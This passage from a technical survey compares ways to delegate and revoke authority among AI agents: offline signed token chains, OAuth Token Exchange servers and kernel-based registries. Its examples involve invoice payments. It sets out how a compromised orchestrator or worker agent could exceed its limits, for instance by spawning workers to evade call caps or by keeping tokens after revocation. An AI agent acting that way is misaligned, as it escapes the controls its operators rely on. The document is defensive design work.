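Evidence conflicts on whether Progent preserves an agent's success rate on ordinary tasks. Shi and colleagues report that it does. When Suresh and Gao ran the released software with GPT-4o, it completed 68.04 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 78.35 percent for AgentCap. They explain that Progent's policies often allowed only the argument values the model had anticipated. Their comparison gives AgentCap some advantage, because AgentCap's authors knew the benchmark's tasks when they wrote its policies, whereas Progent had to write a policy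 for each task as it arrived.

One reply to the objection is that some permissions can be looser than others. Progent and CapScope allowed most reading by default and restricted actions more closely. In the example, the worker could read all three invoices to find the outstanding one but pay only that one. This makes the lookup easier but gives up some confidentiality.

Another approach is to restrict where a value comes from instead of predicting it. AgentCap would let a worker pay a supplier nobody had anticipated, provided a trusted record named that supplier. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* accepts that useful agents need authority that can change, but argues that more consequential changes should be harder to obtain.

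These replies are less convincing for open-ended work, which may have no trusted records to check a request against. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that their small repairs aren't representative of large software changes or long-running work, where missing permissions and requests for approval may be more common. None of these experiments followed developers over time to see whether they loosened the permissions after repeated failures.

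## Should a central server take part in each delegation?

So far, the orchestrator has signed the worker's token by itself, so nobody can object before the worker uses a token that grants too much. A central server could examine each delegation first. But the company would then depend on that server whenever an agent delegates, and an attacker who controlled it could issue permissions to anyone.

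### The case for signing offline

In the offline design, the company needs the root issuer only once per task. The root issuer can shut down after signing the root token at 12:00, and the orchestrator can still create workers until 13:00. Verifiers can check the chain using only the trust anchor, though a payment service still needs its record of used proofs.

Delegating without a central server suits tasks that split into many small parts. An orchestrator with 1,000 invoices can sign 1,000 narrow tokens on its own machine without waiting for a network reply. If each token required a server request, developers would have a reason to create fewer tokens with broader permissions.

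The root issuer is also easier to protect than a server that approves every delegation. It signs one token per task and can refuse connections from workers. The approving server has to accept requests from every agent that delegates, including compromised ones.

### The case for asking a server

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (IETF RFC 8693, 2020) is the existing standard for this design. In the payment example, the server would apply the company's policy and sign a new token with the clerk as its subject and the worker as its current actor.

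The orchestrator's request must include an actor token that identifies the worker. Without it, the server can only issue an impersonation token, which identifies the clerk but no agent, so the payment service couldn't distinguish the worker's payment from the clerk's own.

Sweeney gives the server a larger role. His Delegation Server calls outside services with the user's stored credentials. It also issues every worker's token, after checking that the requested permissions are a strict subset of the parent's.

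A central server can enforce limits that depend on earlier events, such as the maximum number of calls that Sweeney's permissions can include. A limit of one payment would stop a compromised worker from paying 240 every second for five minutes. No constraint in an AAT token can do this. But Sweeney doesn't say whether a child's calls count towards its parent's limit. If they don't, an orchestrator limited to ten calls could create twenty workers that are each allowed nine.

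The server could also cap the number of workers per orchestrator, or stop the same agent from both adding a supplier and paying it. It could ask the clerk before approving an unusual request. An orchestrator that signs offline could follow the same rules, but a compromised one would ignore them.

Two papers from one research team put a trusted program, called a kernel, between an agent and its private key. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a central registry that signs an identity card for each agent, stating the most that the agent may ever do. To create a worker, the orchestrator sends a request to its kernel, which compares the requested permissions with the orchestrator's card, checks the delegation depth and generates the worker's keys. The registry then issues the worker's card.

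*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents with this kernel built in. An agent can't create a worker by itself, just as an ordinary program can't give itself access to another user's files. This protection fails if the agent can reach its tools without going through the kernel.

In the InterSAGE paper, Zou and colleagues call the limits in their cards structural because a later policy mistake can't widen a signed card. Their security argument still depends on an honest registry and an intact kernel. They present a design and leave formal verification and performance tests to later work.

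### What the record of earlier agents is worth

Under the IETF standard, a verifier must base access decisions only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors listed in the token are "informational only". If the worker's token lists the orchestrator as an earlier actor, the payment service can't refuse the payment for that reason, even if it knows that the orchestrator is compromised. The company would have to revoke the token or change the server's policy.

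This rule limits the damage from false histories, such as those in the splicing claim. But the history contains names, not permissions, so, unlike an AAT chain, it can't show whether each step narrowed the authority.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a claim that marks a token as following stricter rules for its history. A company can then base access decisions on which agents were involved and in what order. The server either vouches for the history by itself or also collects a signature from each agent for that agent's step. Tokens without the claim keep their ordinary meaning under the standard.

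### Calls and outages

Suppose the orchestrator gives ten invoices to ten workers. Each worker reads one invoice and makes one payment, so there are 20 tool calls. Leaving out logins, the root token and the record of used proofs, the central server receives this many requests:

| Design | To create ten workers' tokens | During 20 tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Offline chain | 0 | 0 |
| Token Exchange, with signatures checked locally | 10 | 0 |
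| Token Exchange, with a live lookup for every call | 10 | 20 |
| Delegation Server | 10 | 20 |

In the last row, the 20 requests replace the workers' direct calls to the tools.

If the server fails at 12:03, an offline orchestrator can continue to delegate. With Token Exchange and local checks, existing workers can finish their tasks, but the orchestrator can't create new ones. With live lookups or the Delegation Server, every payment stops. A verifier could accept tokens while the lookup service is down, but then an attacker with a revoked token could block the lookup to get it accepted.

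InterSAGE adds requests when two agents first establish trust. If they establish it directly, each agent's kernel has to contact the registry, though it can store other agents' cards to make fewer requests. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the registry must be highly available.

### Privacy and work across organizations

Everyone who checks an offline chain can see the parent's permissions. If supplier B's bank verifies the worker's payment, it can see from the root token that the company also pays suppliers A and C, up to 5,000 each time. A server can instead issue a token that contains only supplier B's name and the amount, 240.

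But every delegation is then visible to the server. The Delegation Server also handles the content of every request and reply, so it would have access to the text of invoice 102.

The IETF standard advises servers to put only necessary data in tokens, and sometimes to replace the user's name with a pseudonym. Prasad and colleagues let the server disclose the whole list of agents, part of it, or only the current one. Their example for the last option is a bank's wire payments. If the server hides earlier agents, the recipient can't base a decision on them.

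Offline chains are simpler across organizations, because the supplier's bank needs only the company's trust anchor. With servers, the company's server typically issues a grant, the worker presents it to the bank's server, and that server issues its own token. The OAuth identity chaining specification defines this exchange. Sweeney notes that it preserves identity between organizations but doesn't restrict what each agent may do.

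InterSAGE doesn't allow delegation between organizations, because a worker's card inherits its parent's organization. Agents from two organizations can still cooperate, but only with permissions that appear on both cards. If the orchestrator's card allows payments to A, B and C, and the other company's agent has a card that allows payments to B and D, their session allows payments only to B.

### If an attacker controls the server

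An attacker who controls a Token Exchange server can issue a token for 5,000 to supplier C without involving the orchestrator. The payment service receives a token with a valid signature from the server and has no separate evidence that the orchestrator agreed.

Sweeney's server also signs a receipt for each delegation, listing the identifiers of both tokens and both agents. These receipts let an auditor check the history without trusting the agents, but a compromised server could sign false ones.

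The stored credentials are a greater risk. An attacker who obtained them could use the outside services directly, without a delegation token, until the company cancelled the credentials at each service. Sweeney's security analysis covers compromised agents but not a compromised Delegation Server. Zou and colleagues, however, write that a compromise of their registry would be catastrophic.

The offline design has a similar weak point. Anyone who steals the root issuer's private key can sign a root token for any amount, naming their own key as the holder. But the company can isolate this key more easily, and the root issuer doesn't have to store credentials for outside services.

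### Records signed by both the server and the orchestrator

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two designs. A server still issues every token, but the token includes a record of each delegation. For the payment, the record names the orchestrator, the worker and the time, and can include the delegated permissions. The server signs the record, and the orchestrator can sign the same fields.

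If the verifier requires signatures from both the orchestrator and the server, neither can create a delegation alone, even if it is compromised. Someone reviewing the payment later can also show that the orchestrator's key was used to approve it.

However, Liu and colleagues require only the server's signature and recommend the orchestrator's. A verifier should check the orchestrator's signature if it is present. A compromised server could leave that signature out, and a verifier that followed only the mandatory rules would still accept the token. To get the extra protection, the company has to configure its verifiers to reject records without both signatures.

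The orchestrator's signature also covers less than it does in an AAT token. The record contains neither the new token's identifier nor its expiry time, so a compromised server could copy a genuine record into a later token. Liu and colleagues recommend that verifiers compare the record's time with the token's time of issue, which would catch old records. The record can also omit the permissions, in which case the orchestrator has confirmed only who received authority, and the server decides how much.

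Permissions can be OAuth scopes or policies in a general language such as Rego. Each policy must be equal to or narrower than the one before it, but comparing two Rego policies may sometimes be impossible. A verifier may then rely on the server's signature as evidence that the server compared them.

One of the draft's examples breaks this rule. The first agent delegates a policy that permits only the action `cart_op`. The second agent then delegates a policy that permits `inventory_check` for item 123, which the first policy doesn't allow. A server that compared the policies as written would have to reject the second delegation.

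The server can also ask the user to approve a delegation. It pauses the orchestrator's request and shows the clerk a page with the worker's identity and permissions. After the clerk approves, the orchestrator sends the request again. Liu and colleagues recommend this for agents the user hasn't authorized before, for delegations to another organization, and for high-risk operations such as financial transactions. Ten payment workers could therefore require ten approvals, unless the clerk had given a standing authorization that covered them.

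Each record adds about 500 to 1,000 bytes to the token, so five delegations add 2.5 to 5 KB. The server can instead store the records and put only a reference in the token, but the verifier then has to make another request to read them.

### Revoking a token before it expires

Revocation means ending a token's validity before its stated expiry. Suppose the company discovers that a worker or the orchestrator is compromised. It can limit further use of the token in three ways:

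- **Expiry.** The company does nothing and waits for the token to run out. This requires no messages but works only if tokens are short-lived.
- **Status list.** The issuer publishes a signed list of revoked tokens, and each verifier downloads it at regular intervals. Between downloads, the verifier can work offline.
- **Live lookup.** The verifier asks a server about the token before each call. OAuth calls this token introspection. It gives the most current answer but needs a connection for every call, and the server learns when and where the worker uses its token.

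With a status list, a revoked token can remain usable until it expires or until the verifier downloads the new list, whichever comes first:

`longest use after revocation = min(remaining lifetime, time between downloads)`

The worker's token lasts 5 minutes and the orchestrator's lasts 60. Suppose verifiers download the list every 10 minutes, and the company revokes each token immediately after issue. The worst cases are:

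| Method | Worker's token | Orchestrator's token |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry only | 5 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Status list every 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Live lookup | Until the server records the revocation | Until the server records the revocation |

The list doesn't guarantee any extra protection for the worker's token. If the verifier downloads the list at 12:04 and again at 12:14, the token expires at 12:10, before the verifier learns of the revocation. A download at 12:07 would stop the worker earlier. If download times are random relative to when the token is issued, there is an even chance that one falls within the token's five-minute lifetime. The list then reduces the average use after revocation from 5 minutes to 3 minutes 45 seconds, but the worst case is still 5 minutes.

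For the orchestrator's token, the list cuts the worst case from 60 minutes to 10. At one 5,000 payment per second, the possible loss falls from 18 million to 3 million, so the company still needs a limit on total spending. The 10-minute worst case holds only if the issuer updates the list at once and the verifier stops accepting tokens when a download fails.

Liu and colleagues require at least one of three measures: token lifetimes of about 5 to 15 minutes, live lookups, or notifications when a server revokes a token. A company that relies only on short lifetimes meets this requirement but cannot stop a token before it expires. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that looking up every delegation in a chain may be impractical across organizations or under heavy traffic.

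Sweeney requires the Delegation Server to invalidate a revoked token within one second. No method recovers money that the worker has already paid.

### Revoking a token and its descendants

If the company revokes the orchestrator's token, the workers' tokens should stop working too. Otherwise, a compromised orchestrator could sign tokens for other keys it controls and keep using those tokens after its own is revoked.

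If a verifier receives the full chain, one entry on the status list is enough to disable the root token and every token below it, including those the root issuer never knew about. The verifier looks up the identifier of every token in the chain and denies the request if any of them is on the list. If a root token had been delegated to ten workers, and each worker had created ten more tokens, one entry would disable all 111.

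Revoking just one worker's token is harder, because the orchestrator chose that token's identifier and may not have reported it. Until the worker uses the token, the company may have to revoke the root token, which stops all ten workers. The orchestrator could report each identifier when it signs the token, but then every delegation would again require a message to a server.

A server that issues every token already knows the tokens' identifiers, but it must also record which token each one was derived from. Sweeney's server uses these links to revoke all of a token's descendants within five seconds, and it reports how many tokens it cancelled. If the company revoked the orchestrator's token, a worker making one payment of 240 per second could still make about five payments, 1,200 in total, before its own token was cancelled.

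Liu and colleagues distinguish revoking a delegation from revoking a token. If the orchestrator revokes its delegation to the worker, everything the worker delegated also becomes invalid, whereas revoking the worker's token affects only that token. A company that finds a compromised worker should therefore revoke the delegation, because the worker may already have passed its permissions to another agent.

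### Should an issuer be able to forbid delegation?

The worker's token in the example allows no further delegation. Karp (2026) argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that such bans make systems less secure because people work around them.

He gives the example of someone who has permission to query and update a database and wants to run a query with a program they don't fully trust. The safe choice is to delegate only the query permission. If the limit on delegation forbids this, the person may give the program their own credential, which also allows updates. The records then can't show whether the person or the program made a change.

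The worker could face the same problem if it uses a separate program to extract text from invoice 102. It can't give that program a token for `read_invoice` alone, and if the two share a key instead, the program can also make payments.

Karp adds that an outsider who sets a depth limit has to guess how another company organizes its work. A limit of three may be enough today but fail when that company adds a security check. An agent that can't share its credentials can still forward requests for someone else. He would replace a ban on delegation with a request such as "Please do not delegate", let people give reasons for exceptions, and log each one. He bases his argument on years of consulting and gives no figures for how often people respond this way.

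The main argument for a ban on delegation is that a compromised worker won't honour a request not to delegate. The ban doesn't stop that worker from forwarding calls for an attacker, but it stops a careless worker from handing tokens to programs that nobody has reviewed. Some decisions also depend on who makes them. If company rules require a particular reviewer to approve payments, that reviewer shouldn't be able to delegate the approval. Liu and colleagues let servers mark some permissions as impossible to delegate.

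The orchestrator can avoid most of this conflict by signing two tokens for the worker. The first covers `read_invoice` and allows one more delegation, which the root token's maximum depth of 2 permits. The second covers `pay_supplier` and allows no further delegation. The worker can then give the text program a token that only allows reading invoice 102, so its developer has no reason to share the key that can be used to pay.

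### Which proposals have working groups adopted?

Sweeney's draft is an individual proposal. Its first page names a working group and says "Standards Track", but neither shows that the group has adopted it. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF. If a working group adopts one, the group takes over the text, and the file name normally begins with `draft-ietf-`.

The table combines the documents' own status with the account that Sweeney gave in July 2026:

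| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange | Published as a standard in January 2020 |
| OAuth identity chaining | OAuth working group document, approved for publication in 2026 |
| WIMSE architecture and Workload Proof Token | WIMSE working group drafts |
| AI Agent Authentication and Authorization | Individual draft; the WIMSE group was discussing adoption |
| AAT draft | Individual draft |
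| Drafts by Sweeney, by Liu and colleagues, and by Prasad and colleagues | Individual drafts |

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* is a general framework that leaves the details of delegation to existing OAuth methods, so adopting it would not settle whether orchestrators should sign tokens themselves. InterSAGE and AgentKernel are research papers, not Internet-Drafts.

In June 2026, the OAuth group's new charter explicitly extended its work to agents that act for users. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) reports that the group held several online meetings in September and planned more for October. The 14 September meeting covered using HTTP Message Signatures to prove possession of a key. Flanagan cautions that the group has not necessarily accepted the proposals it discusses.

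Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless someone updates them. Liu and colleagues' current draft expires on 8 December 2026, Prasad and colleagues' on 17 December, and Sweeney's on 29 January 2027. An earlier individual draft, which would have named the acting agent when the user first gave consent, expired in February 2026.
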